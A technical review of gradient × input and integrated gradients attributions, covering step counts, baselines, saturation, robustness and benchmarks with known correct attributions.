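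Conversely, a faithful attribution can have no relation to the target on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from another input. Suppose $x_1$ is the target plus some independent noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ then recovers the target exactly. With $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 2$, gradient × input and IG both give 5 and −2, which accurately describes the model. The −2 alone would give a downstream model no information about the target, but the model could recover the target by adding the two attributions.

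## How much the values depend on computation and settings

The theorems about IG describe an exact integral, but software approximates it with a finite sum, and the user must choose the number of steps, the baseline and the output. For gradient × input, the user chooses only the output, although the values also depend on how the inputs are stored. Someone reading a heat map may not notice a change in these settings, but it can move an attribution across a fixed threshold or shift the inputs of a trained downstream model.

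### Replacing the integral with a sum

The simplest approximation divides the line from the baseline to the input into $m$ equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the saturated model $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, exact IG from a baseline of zero is 1. The estimate depends on how many integration points fall in the first half of the line, before the gradient drops to 0.

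| Steps | Points with gradient 1 | Estimated IG | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 16 | 7 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 64 | 31 | 0.969 | −0.031 |
| 128 | 63 | 0.984 | −0.016 |

With one step, the result is gradient × input. From four steps on, the gap halves each time the number of steps doubles. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same rate for a variant of IG that follows causal relations between features. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step instead would be exact here for any even number of steps, but only because the kink lies halfway along the line. Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature by default, with 50 unevenly spaced points and unequal weights.

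A program with a threshold of 0.9 would reject this attribution at 8 steps and accept it at 64. A downstream model trained on 64-step attributions would receive systematically smaller values if deployment used 8 steps to save time, so the step count and the rule should be the same in training and deployment.

### How large the gap is in practice

Captum can return the completeness gap as the "convergence delta". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a Distill article, suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output and rerunning with more steps if the gap is relatively large. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, instead divides the gap by the change in output. A gap of 0.01 is 0.1% of a change of 10 but 50% of a change of 0.02, so a limit on the relative gap mostly flags inputs whose output is close to the baseline's.

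Published gaps are often small. In *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) used 128 steps on a small transformer and got an average gap below 0.01. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which assigns contributions to paths through a network, reports a gap below 1% of the change in output with only 8 steps. For *GNN-VIEW*, the gap still varied considerably at 4 steps, and the developers suggest using 8 when a GPU is available.

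An average can hide poor results on individual inputs. In the gene-expression data of *Causal Integrated Gradients*, which have 6,941 features, ordinary IG had a median gap of 0.0033, but the largest gap was about 211,000 times the smallest. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. This took 28% of the points that using 2,048 for every input would have required.

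The number of steps needed also depends on the network. Hesse and colleagues found 128 sufficient for AlexNet. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested language models with 100 to 1,500 steps and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. A developer who changes the network should measure the gap again rather than reuse the old step count.

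### A small gap can hide large errors

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the absolute completeness gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the summed attributions. Errors in individual attributions can be much larger than this gap because they can cancel in the sum, as they can for gradient × input.

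One example is the difference of two saturated models, $[1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)] - [1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_2)]$, at $(2, 2)$. The exact IG attributions are 1 and −1. With four steps, the sum gives 0.5 and −0.5, which are half the correct size, but the gap is exactly zero. With one step, both attributions are 0 and the gap is still zero.

A better check compares the attributions themselves at two step counts. *GNN-VIEW* computes the correlation between the maps at $m$ and $2m$ steps. This can detect changes in the pattern but would not detect the error in the last example, because a common scale factor does not affect correlation. Hesse and colleagues averaged the absolute difference from a 300-step map over all input values, which also detects a change of scale. *Revealing Pathway Interactions* also checked contributions one by one. At 64 steps, their numerical errors were at least a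 hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. At 8 steps, all the contributions for 179 of its 1,012 images were exactly zero, which would be a serious failure for any program that used them as features.

Summaries of attributions can converge in fewer steps than individual values. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses IG to measure how much a visual concept, such as stripes, contributes to a class. Its results at 20 steps were very close to those at 300, with almost the same ranking of concepts. This does not show that 20 steps are enough for individual pixels.

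*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a detector of adversarial text, which is text altered slightly to fool a classifier. The detector uses attributions to decide which words to examine. Going from 10 to 100 IG steps raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.803 to 0.839, and increased the time per text from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds. The ranking of the altered words hardly improved after 25 steps, but detection continued to improve. Developers can therefore choose the step count by measuring its effect on the task, because checking only the ranking would have led them to stop at 25.

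### Choosing a baseline

More steps bring the sum closer to the exact integral for a given baseline, but a different baseline gives a different integral. For the model $2x$ at $x = 3$, IG is 6 from a baseline of 0, 4 from a baseline of 1, and 0 from a baseline of 3. All three values are exact and satisfy completeness.

The Distill article demonstrates the consequences on Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black baseline, black pixels get an attribution of zero, even on the black parts of a killer whale. Any other constant colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. The article also gives a medical example, in which a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but receives no attribution from an all-zero baseline. Its alternatives have drawbacks of their own:

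| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the end of its range farthest from its current value | The baseline still contains much information about the image |
| Blurred image | Smooth the original image | Pixels similar to their neighbours may get too little attribution |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the allowed range | Pixels that happen to match the noise get almost none |
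| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the original image | Chance matches again, and the user must choose the noise level |
| Training images | Draw real images from the training data | One image is arbitrary, and many require more computation |

The baseline can also be an average of the data. Mayank and colleagues used one for a network that detects regions where fast solar wind runs into slow wind. They averaged the first 120 time steps of each sequence, when the wind is usually still calm. This gives the attributions a clear physical meaning, but the baseline changes from one sequence to the next.

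The choice of baseline matters when IG attributions are used as features. With the same black image as the baseline for every input, the attributions sum to the network's score minus a constant. The network's output for a blurred copy of the input or a sequence average varies between inputs, so two inputs with the same score can have different totals. A downstream model may then respond to variation in the baseline's output, which might or might not help with its task.

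Expected gradients average IG over many baselines drawn from data, so no single colour always gets zero attribution. Each sample uses one random baseline and one random point on the line from it to the input. Apart from sampling error, the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. This error shrinks more slowly with added samples than the error of ordinary IG. With 500 samples for each method in the Distill demonstrations, expected gradients were further from completeness. Random sampling also gives a different answer on every run. The random part of the error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Reusing a fixed set of baselines and points makes the result repeatable but does not remove the error.

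The Distill article does not name a best baseline. Someone building a downstream model can compare a few baselines on validation data and then use the best performer throughout. That would show whether the attributions are useful for prediction, but their faithfulness would still depend on whether the baseline sensibly represents a missing input.

### Weighting several baselines

Expected gradients give every baseline equal weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, give more weight to baselines that seem to work better for the image at hand. They compute an IG map from each baseline and mask pixels in order of attribution until the network's score falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. If $D_k$ is the number of pixels this takes for baseline $k$, the weights and the final attributions are

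$$w_k = \frac{1/D_k}{\sum_j 1/D_j}, \qquad \mathrm{WG}_i(x) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x^{(k)}\big).$$

If three baselines require masking 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pixels, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A binary search finds each count without testing every number of pixels. The search relies on the score falling steadily as more pixels are masked, which may not happen in real networks.

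The default set has six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its four corners, and two images of random noise. Tran and colleagues compared the method with expected gradients on seven ImageNet classifiers. The method did 19% to 36% better on a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the score drops, with a faster drop counting as better. Some improvement is expected, because the method already gives more weight to baselines that do well at a very similar task. The attributions also overlapped 6% to 19% more with the object, which is a less circular comparison.

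The weights make these attributions harder to use as numbers. The attributions add up to the score minus a weighted average of the baselines' outputs, and the weights change with the image. Two images with the same score can therefore have different totals, even with the same fixed baselines. Tran and colleagues also note that the masking runs require extra computation. That computation may still be worthwhile for a map that ranks pixels better, but a numerical feature should be judged by whether its values help on new inputs.

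### When the stored inputs shift

At $x = 3$, the model $f(x) = 2x$ outputs 6, and gradient × input is also 6. If another program stores each input as $u = x + 1$, with a bias that compensates for the shift, the model becomes $\tilde f(u) = 2u - 2$. The same physical input is now $u = 4$. The output is still 6 and the gradient is still 2, but gradient × input is now $4 \times 2 = 8$.

| | Original storage | One unit higher |
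|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 4 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 8 |
| IG, baseline stored as 0 | 6 | 8 |
| IG, baseline moved with the input | 6 | 6 |

IG has the same problem if its baseline stays at zero, because zero now represents a different physical input, whose output is −2. Completeness still holds, since $6 - (-2) = 8$. Moving the baseline to 1 restores the original value, because $2 \times (4 - 1) = 6$. Subtracting the same baseline from the input in gradient × input also restores it.

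*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, lists insensitivity to such shifts as a requirement for attributions. Gradient × input can fail this requirement under ordinary image preprocessing. The usual ImageNet recipe takes a red value between 0 and 1, subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229, so 0.3 becomes about −0.81. If the output rises by 1 per unit of the original red value, gradient × input is 0.3 before preprocessing but −0.185 after it. The division cancels out, but the subtraction changes the sign. A program that keeps only positive attributions would keep the first value and discard the second.

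In the toy model, the error is always 2, so adjusting a threshold by 2 would correct it. In a deep network, the error for each input value is the shift multiplied by the gradient, which varies from image to image, so no single threshold adjustment can restore the old decisions. A downstream model trained after the preprocessing change can adapt to the new values, but one trained before it should not receive them.

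### Where along the path the attributions arise

IG is meant to collect gradients where the output rises and so avoid the saturated region near the input. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that the saturated part of the line from the baseline to the input often contributes more to the attributions than the rest. The paper splits the line at the first point where the output has made 90% of its change, and calls the part of the integral before this point Left-IG and the part after it Right-IG. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet images, using logits, a zero baseline and 200 steps.

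| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Absolute attributions, Right-IG ÷ Left-IG | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Cosine similarity, Left-IG and Right-IG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, full IG and Left-IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, full IG and Right-IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means two maps have the same pattern regardless of scale, and 0 means they have nothing in common. On all three networks, the full IG map was more similar to the saturated part than to the unsaturated part. When the split was set at 99% of the change in output, the saturated part still had larger absolute attributions on Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, but not on VGG-19.

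By completeness, the Right-IG attributions sum to only 10% of the change in output. Individual attributions can still be large, because positive and negative values cancel in the sum. Suppose two pixels each move from 0 to 1, and their gradients are 5 and −5 over the last 70% of the line. The output does not change there, but this stretch gives the first pixel an attribution of 3.5 and the second −3.5.

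The 3.5 and −3.5 cancel, so the total stays correct. But the positive sums in *XC* would include only the 3.5, and a sum of absolute values would increase by 7. These features might still help a downstream model if saturation is related to its target, but their size would be a poor measure of how much the pixels helped to raise the output.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the noise in IG maps to the same mechanism. The gradient at points on the line can be more than ten times as large as its component along the line, and only that component changes the output as the input moves along the line. Because gradients at different points tend to be correlated, the rest may not average out as it would if it pointed in random directions. Pixels that do not matter can therefore accumulate large attributions.

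Their remedy, Guided IG, changes the path. At each step it selects the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, for example the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their final value, and moves only these towards the image. This postpones changes to the most sensitive pixels. Completeness still holds in the exact integral, as it does for any path. But because the path depends on gradients measured along the way, a program cannot compute the steps for one image in parallel as it can for IG, and small differences in the gradients can change which pixels move first.

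Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the line before relying on the attributions. An automated system could record the position of the split and the share of absolute attribution after it for every input. An unusual share would be a warning sign that the saturated region dominates the feature.

### Logits and probabilities

The scale of the totals depends on which output is attributed. Suppose a network has two classes, each with a probability of 0.5 at the baseline. For predictions of 0.99 and 0.999, IG attributions of the difference between the two logits sum to 4.6 and 6.9, while those of the probability sum to 0.49 and 0.499. The second total is 50% larger than the first for logits but 2% larger for probabilities, so a threshold chosen for logits cannot be reused for probabilities.

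Computing attributions for probabilities can reduce the influence of the saturated stretch. Miglani and colleagues point out that the factor $p(1-p)$ in a probability's gradient can shrink the gradients late along the line. The effect is much stronger for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Logit attributions have a different weakness, because they can differ between networks that make the same predictions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, even if the number depends on the input. A network with logits $3x$ and $x$ therefore makes the same predictions as one with $2x$ and $0$. At $x = 1$, the attribution of the first logit is 3 in one network and 2 in the other, under both gradient × input and IG from zero. The usual training loss for classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks. The attribution of the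 difference between the two logits is 2 in both networks.

Mayank and colleagues use logits. Their network produces one per time step, and they add up only those for the steps that experts labelled as part of an event, or all of them if the sequence has no label. This suits a study of past events, but a downstream model trained on attributions from labelled sequences would receive a different quantity in deployment, where labels are unavailable. The rule for selecting the output must therefore use only information that is also available in deployment.

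### Small changes to the input

Miglani and colleagues also measured how much IG changes under slight random noise. They changed each value of the preprocessed image by at most 0.05, which is about 3 of the 256 brightness levels with the usual ImageNet preprocessing. For each image, they made ten noisy copies and recorded the largest change in the map, relative to the size of the original map. This change averaged 57% for Inception-v3, 81% for ResNet-50 and 71% for VGG-19. Left-IG was somewhat more stable, at 53%, 77% and 60%. These are large changes for noise that a viewer would hardly see. However, they were measured pixel by pixel over whole maps, and a sum over a region may change less.

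*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) compares all three methods under deliberate attacks. The tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and a ResNet-18 trained to make its predictions and IG maps robust. One attack limited the Euclidean length of the whole input change to 0.1, and the other limited the change in each input value. The table gives the average change in the direction and values of the map, with the average theoretical bound in brackets.

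| Attack limit | Method | Change in direction | Euclidean change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change | Plain gradient | 6.9° (7.4°) | 0.09 (0.31) |
| Whole change | Gradient × input | 0.5° (2.6°) | 0.07 (0.46) |
| Whole change | IG | 1.8° (3.8°) | 0.02 (0.17) |
| Each input value | Plain gradient | 21.9° (27.1°) | 0.41 (0.85) |
| Each input value | Gradient × input | 7.0° (50.6°) | 0.07 (0.69) |
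| Each input value | IG | 23.2° (35.0°) | 0.25 (0.52) |

Gradient × input changed direction least under both attacks, so averaging gradients along a line did not make IG more stable here. However, gradient × input had the loosest worst-case bound of the three under the second attack. The network was specially trained, which limits how far the comparison applies to ordinary classifiers, and the attack on the whole change was designed to alter predictions rather than attributions.

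The bound comes from treating the attribution map as a function of the input. Its derivative is a matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value, $\xi_{\max}$, is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a small change. If the map is approximately linear nearby and the change $\delta$ has Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, then for an attribution map $A$

$$\lVert A(x + \delta) - A(x) \rVert_2 \leq \xi_{\max}\, \varepsilon.$$

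For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, gradient × input is $2x^2 = 18$ and its derivative is $4x = 12$, so the bound for a change of 0.1 in $x$ is 1.2. The value at $x = 3.1$ is 19.22, a change of 1.22, which slightly exceeds the bound because the function is curved. IG from zero is $x^2$, so its bound is 0.6 and its actual change is 0.61.

In Wang and Kong's tests with IG, up to 6.2% of the attacked maps exceeded the simple bound on one dataset and model. They multiply the bound by a correction factor measured for each input, and the corrected bound held for all the attacks they tried. They also replaced every ReLU with a smooth approximation, because the derivative of a ReLU network's gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't capture the gradient's jumps at the kinks. The bound is therefore evidence about the smoothed network and doesn't provide a guarantee for the original one.

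Where the bound holds, it can show whether an attribution could cross a threshold, because no single attribution can change by more than the whole map does. With a bound of 0.17, an attribution of 0.3 cannot fall below 0.13, so it stays above a threshold of 0.1. For a sum of attributions over 100 input values, the bound grows by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, to 1.7.

Routine processing can change attribution maps, as attacks can. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) compared maps from Inception V3 before and after JPEG compression. They report the negative logarithm of the mean squared difference, so higher values mean more stable maps. IG scored 2.6 and Guided IG 0.8, which means the squared error for Guided IG was about 6 times as large if the logarithm is natural, or about 60 times if it is base 10. They also found that Guided IG produced strikingly different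 maps on a GPU and a CPU, so an old threshold is worth retesting after any change of hardware.

This kind of noise flips decisions near a fixed threshold in both directions. A downstream model trained on data with the same noise can learn to give unstable attributions less weight, but a model trained only on clean images may rely on those attributions too heavily.

### Retraining the network

The experiments on small input changes keep the network fixed, so they do not measure how much attributions change when a team retrains it. Accuracy is a poor indicator of that change. According to the Distill article, different ImageNet architectures can perform well and still have very different attribution maps.

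Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. The models $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_2$ then give the same output on every image, so training data cannot distinguish them. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, gradient × input and IG from zero both give $(2, 0)$ for the first model, $(1, 1)$ for the second and $(0, 2)$ for the third. A threshold of 1.5 on the first pixel's attribution would accept only the first model, and a downstream model that had learned to use this attribution would receive a different value whenever one model replaced another. The two attributions sum to 2 in all three cases.

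Real pixels are only partly redundant, so summing over a region will not always remove the difference. After retraining a network, a team can run the old and new versions on the same validation images and compare the features that the downstream model receives. If the features' distribution or their relation to the target has changed, the team needs to set the threshold again or retrain the downstream model.

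## Tests on models whose correct attributions are known

Nobody knows the correct attribution of a pixel in an ordinary trained network, so comparing gradient × input with IG cannot show which one is right. Researchers can instead fix the correct answer in advance, either by building a model so that they know how it uses every input, or by training a network as usual on data built so that only some inputs carry information about the label.

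### Known models and known data

Known data is easier to work with and keeps the network realistic, but it shows only which inputs the network could have used, not which it did use. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the difference with a training set of two images. Each has one shape in the centre and another near the edge, and either shape is enough to tell the images apart. The trained network classified both images correctly, but it had learned to ignore the centre. It was still right on both when given only the edge shapes, but with only the central shapes it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

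An attribution of zero for the central shape would be correct for this network, but it would count as an error in a test designed on the assumption that both shapes matter. A low score on a test with known data can therefore come from either the network or the attribution method. A high score can also mislead, since a method that highlights whatever stands out in an image may score well without reflecting the network at all.

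When a model's correct attributions are known, any error must come from the attribution method. But someone has to set the model's weights by hand, and the model may then behave differently from a trained network.

### AttributionLab: a network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues built a network that finds the most common colour in an image. Its smallest part checks whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

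$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

This gives 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. Two such checks together recognise one particular number, and three number detectors recognise a colour with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big), \qquad C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

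Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each colour. The count is the logit of that colour's class, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities.

Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey (20, 20, 20) background. Every pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, so its correct attribution is 1. Pixels of the other three colours lower that probability and get −1, and background pixels get 0.

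To score a map, Zhang and colleagues divide its positive values by the largest positive value and its negative values by the size of the most negative one. With $a_j$ for the rescaled attributions and $g_j$ for the correct values, they compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a method passes if it scores at least 0.5. If four pixels should get 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the map gives them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. Each method gets separate scores for positive and negative attributions, and another for all attributions regardless of sign. The separate scores can expose errors that the combined one hides. DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT, passed on the combined score but failed on both separate ones, because it found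 the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

IG failed with a black baseline but passed with the background colour as its baseline, although the two colours look almost the same. The failure came from extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour, including black, and feed into the counting layers through random connections. These channels imitate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. If a black pixel raises a count by 0.3, changing it to the background colour lowers the count by 0.3, so IG gives −0.3 to a background pixel that has no effect in the actual image. This value correctly measures the change from black, but it is an error when the correct answer treats the background as neutral.

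In a second task, the network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Black is the right baseline here, and IG had the best possible precision and recall on nearly every image.

Zhang and colleagues did not test gradient × input. LRP matched IG on the white-pixel task, but only LRP's ε form is known to equal gradient × input on ReLU networks, so that result is at most a hint of how gradient × input would perform. For the colour network, its attributions can be calculated from the formulas. At a pixel of colour (255, 127, 0), PyTorch would compute a slope of 1 for each channel of the matching detector, so the pixel's attribution for the logit would be 255 + 127 + 0 = 382. A white pixel would get 765 for the logit of white. Each of these pixels adds exactly 1 to its colour's count. Background pixels would correctly get 0, so gradient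 × input would find the right pixels, but their attributions would depend on their brightness.

### Cutting parts of an image off from the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, keep the weights of trained ImageNet classifiers and control only which parts of the image can reach the output. They arrange four images in a two-by-two grid, using only images that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on their own. They then compute attributions for the class of one image and measure how much of the positive attribution falls inside its cell:

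$$\text{localisation score} = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside the cell}}{\text{positive attribution over the whole grid}}.$$

This is almost the same quantity as the share inside the box in *XC*, but without the threshold. It is 0.25 if attribution is spread evenly over the grid and 1 if it all falls in the correct cell.

In the grid pointing game, an older test that they also use, the network processes four images of different classes together. A low score doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong, because the network may use the other images too. If two cells show different breeds of dog, for example, features of one dog can raise the network's output for the other's breed.

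Rao and colleagues designed DiFull to remove this ambiguity. It passes each image through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own classification head, which turns the final feature maps into class scores. The chosen output then depends on only one image, so any attribution to the other three is wrong. Two of the images share a class, to test for methods that highlight everything related to that class. Grad-CAM fails this test because it highlights both images.

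Gradient × input and IG both scored almost perfectly on DiFull, at the input and at deeper layers. This was inevitable at the input, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero and both methods multiply by gradients. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, call DiFull a coarse sanity check that a good method must pass, though passing does not prove that a method is good. DiFull does not test whether the values inside the correct cell are right.

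On the grid pointing game, both methods did poorly at the input, where positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Their scores improved steadily at deeper layers, and at the last convolutional layer they roughly matched Grad-CAM's. The same trend appeared in the 2023 experiments on seven convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152.

Attributions for a deeper layer use its activations instead of the pixels and cover only the part of the network after that layer. In a ResNet, only averaging and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so the two methods must agree there if the output is a logit and the baseline is zero. Their good scores at that depth are therefore no reason to prefer either method for pixels.

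Rao and colleagues smoothed each map with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces every value with a weighted average of nearby values, and found a difference at the input. The table shows the rank correlation, over the test grids, between the resulting localisation scores and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer.

| Method at the input | VGG11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| IG, no smoothing | 0.34 | 0.18 |
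| IG, 129-pixel kernel | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input, no smoothing | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Gradient × input, 129-pixel kernel | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The localisation scores showed a pattern similar to the agreement with Grad-CAM, which does not prove that a map is correct. Smoothing improved the scores of IG on both networks, but those of gradient × input only on VGG11. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation explained the difference, since ResNet-18 has it and the standard VGG11 does not. When they used a VGG11 with batch normalisation, smoothing no longer systematically improved gradient × input.

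Their explanation is that batch normalisation centres the signals around zero, which scrambles the signs of individual contributions and moves information into the biases. Gradient × input leaves out the local intercept, which contains the effect of the biases. Summing attributions over a box resembles smoothing them, so in networks with batch normalisation these sums may be less reliable for gradient × input than for IG.

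### XAI-TRIS: shapes on misleading backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, use known data. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels in grey and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L. There are four tasks:

| Task | How the classes differ |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the background's values |
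| Rigid | A T or an L at any position, in any of four orientations |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, each added or subtracted, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign |

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a shape contains information about the noise under the shape. A network can use that pixel to subtract the noise, which makes the pixel a suppressor variable, like $x_2$ in the earlier model $x_1 - x_2$.

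Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression for the linear task, and a fully connected and a convolutional network for all four tasks. They tested 16 attribution methods, including the plain gradient and IG with a zero baseline. One measure is the share of absolute attribution that falls on the shapes' pixels. The rest falls on pixels without information about the class. Another measure, based on the earth mover's distance, is how far the attribution would have to move to match the shapes.

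The share that an evenly spread map gets varies by task. In three of the tasks, the correct pixels make up at least 512 of the 4,096, or 12.5%. The rigid task uses one smaller shape of 64 pixels, or 1.6%, before blurring widens its edges. A share of 10% would therefore be worse than an even map's in those three tasks but could be better in the rigid task.

Clark and colleagues found no best method, and they describe the methods' performance as fairly similar within most combinations of task and network. Smoothed backgrounds usually drew more attribution away from the shapes than independent noise did, most clearly in the rigid task. In the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods. This filter is a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network, so a map can score well on a test with known data without containing any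 information about the model.

Gradient × input was not among the 16 methods, but the IG result for two-class logistic regression also applies to it. The gradient of such a model has the same direction at every point on the line from zero to the input, so the two methods' maps differ only by a common factor, which affects neither measure. The study gives no evidence about gradient × input for the other networks.

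Whether the low shares count against the attribution methods depends on what an attribution should mean. Clark and colleagues call a pixel important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so they treat attribution to a suppressor as a false positive. But a faithful method has to give a suppressor a value if the network uses it. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may use only some of a shape's pixels. The share on the shapes does not penalise a method for leaving out the unused pixels, but it counts all attribution to suppressors as an error.

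### AGOP-IxG: a benchmark with tables of numbers

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compares gradient × input and IG directly, on data with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding some noise. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features. The sparse task also uses five features, but with squares, sines and products. The interaction task uses six:

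$$s_0 = x_0 x_1 + x_2, \qquad s_1 = x_3 x_4 + x_5, \qquad s_2 = x_0 x_3 + x_1 x_4.$$

The remaining features are pure noise. Katakam trained an ordinary fully connected network for each task and divided the absolute attributions for the predicted class by their sum. He compared the results with the correct shares in three ways. Rank correlation measures how closely the two orderings agree, where 1 means they are identical. Top-$k$ precision is the proportion of the $k$ largest correct attributions that are also among the method's $k$ largest, where $k$ is the number of informative features. The noise share is the fraction of the attribution on noise features. The figures are averages over four runs, each with new data and a new network.

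| Task | Method | Rank correlation | Top-$k$ precision | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |
| Linear | IG | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Sparse | Gradient × input | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.461 |
| Sparse | IG | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Interaction | Gradient × input | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
| Interaction | IG | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |

Both methods did better than an even split over all features, which would give a noise share of 0.75 in the first two tasks and 0.70 in the third. IG had a modest advantage on the linear task and almost none on the others. It took about 2 seconds per dataset, compared with 0.01 for gradient × input.

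The comparison favors gradient × input, however, because for the two nonlinear tasks Katakam computes the correct shares by applying that method to the true score. For $s_0 = x_0 x_1 + x_2$ at $x_0 = x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, gradient × input gives 1, 1 and 0.8, so the benchmark ranks $x_2$ last. IG from zero splits the product and gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which ranks $x_2$ first. This ranking would count as an error even if the network had learned the score perfectly. IG still did as well as gradient × input.

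The network may also have learned different scores, since adding the same function to every logit changes the attributions but not the predictions.

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient by a matrix that summarises the gradients over the training data, which suppresses directions that rarely matter. It reduced the noise share to 0.066, 0.244 and 0.402 on the three tasks. This could mean that gradient × input and IG exaggerate the role of the noise features, but some of the attribution that AGOP-IxG removes may have been faithful to the network. The networks for the two nonlinear tasks fitted their training data perfectly, including labels that the added noise had changed, and they may have used the noise features to do so.

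### Order, location, sign and size

The tests differ in which properties of an attribution they score:

| Test | Known in advance | Order | Location | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | How the network uses each pixel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rao and colleagues, DiFull | Which cells can affect the output | No | By cell | Positive values only |
| Rao and colleagues, grid pointing game | Which cell shows the class | No | By cell | Positive values only |
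| Clark and colleagues | Which pixels relate to the class | Partly | Yes | No |
| Katakam | The formula behind the labels | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these tests checks whether attribution sizes are comparable across inputs, which a downstream model needs, because they all remove each map's overall scale by rescaling it or computing shares of its total. Most of them still respond to relative sizes within a map. In AttributionLab, for instance, recall falls when pixels that should have equal values get uneven ones.

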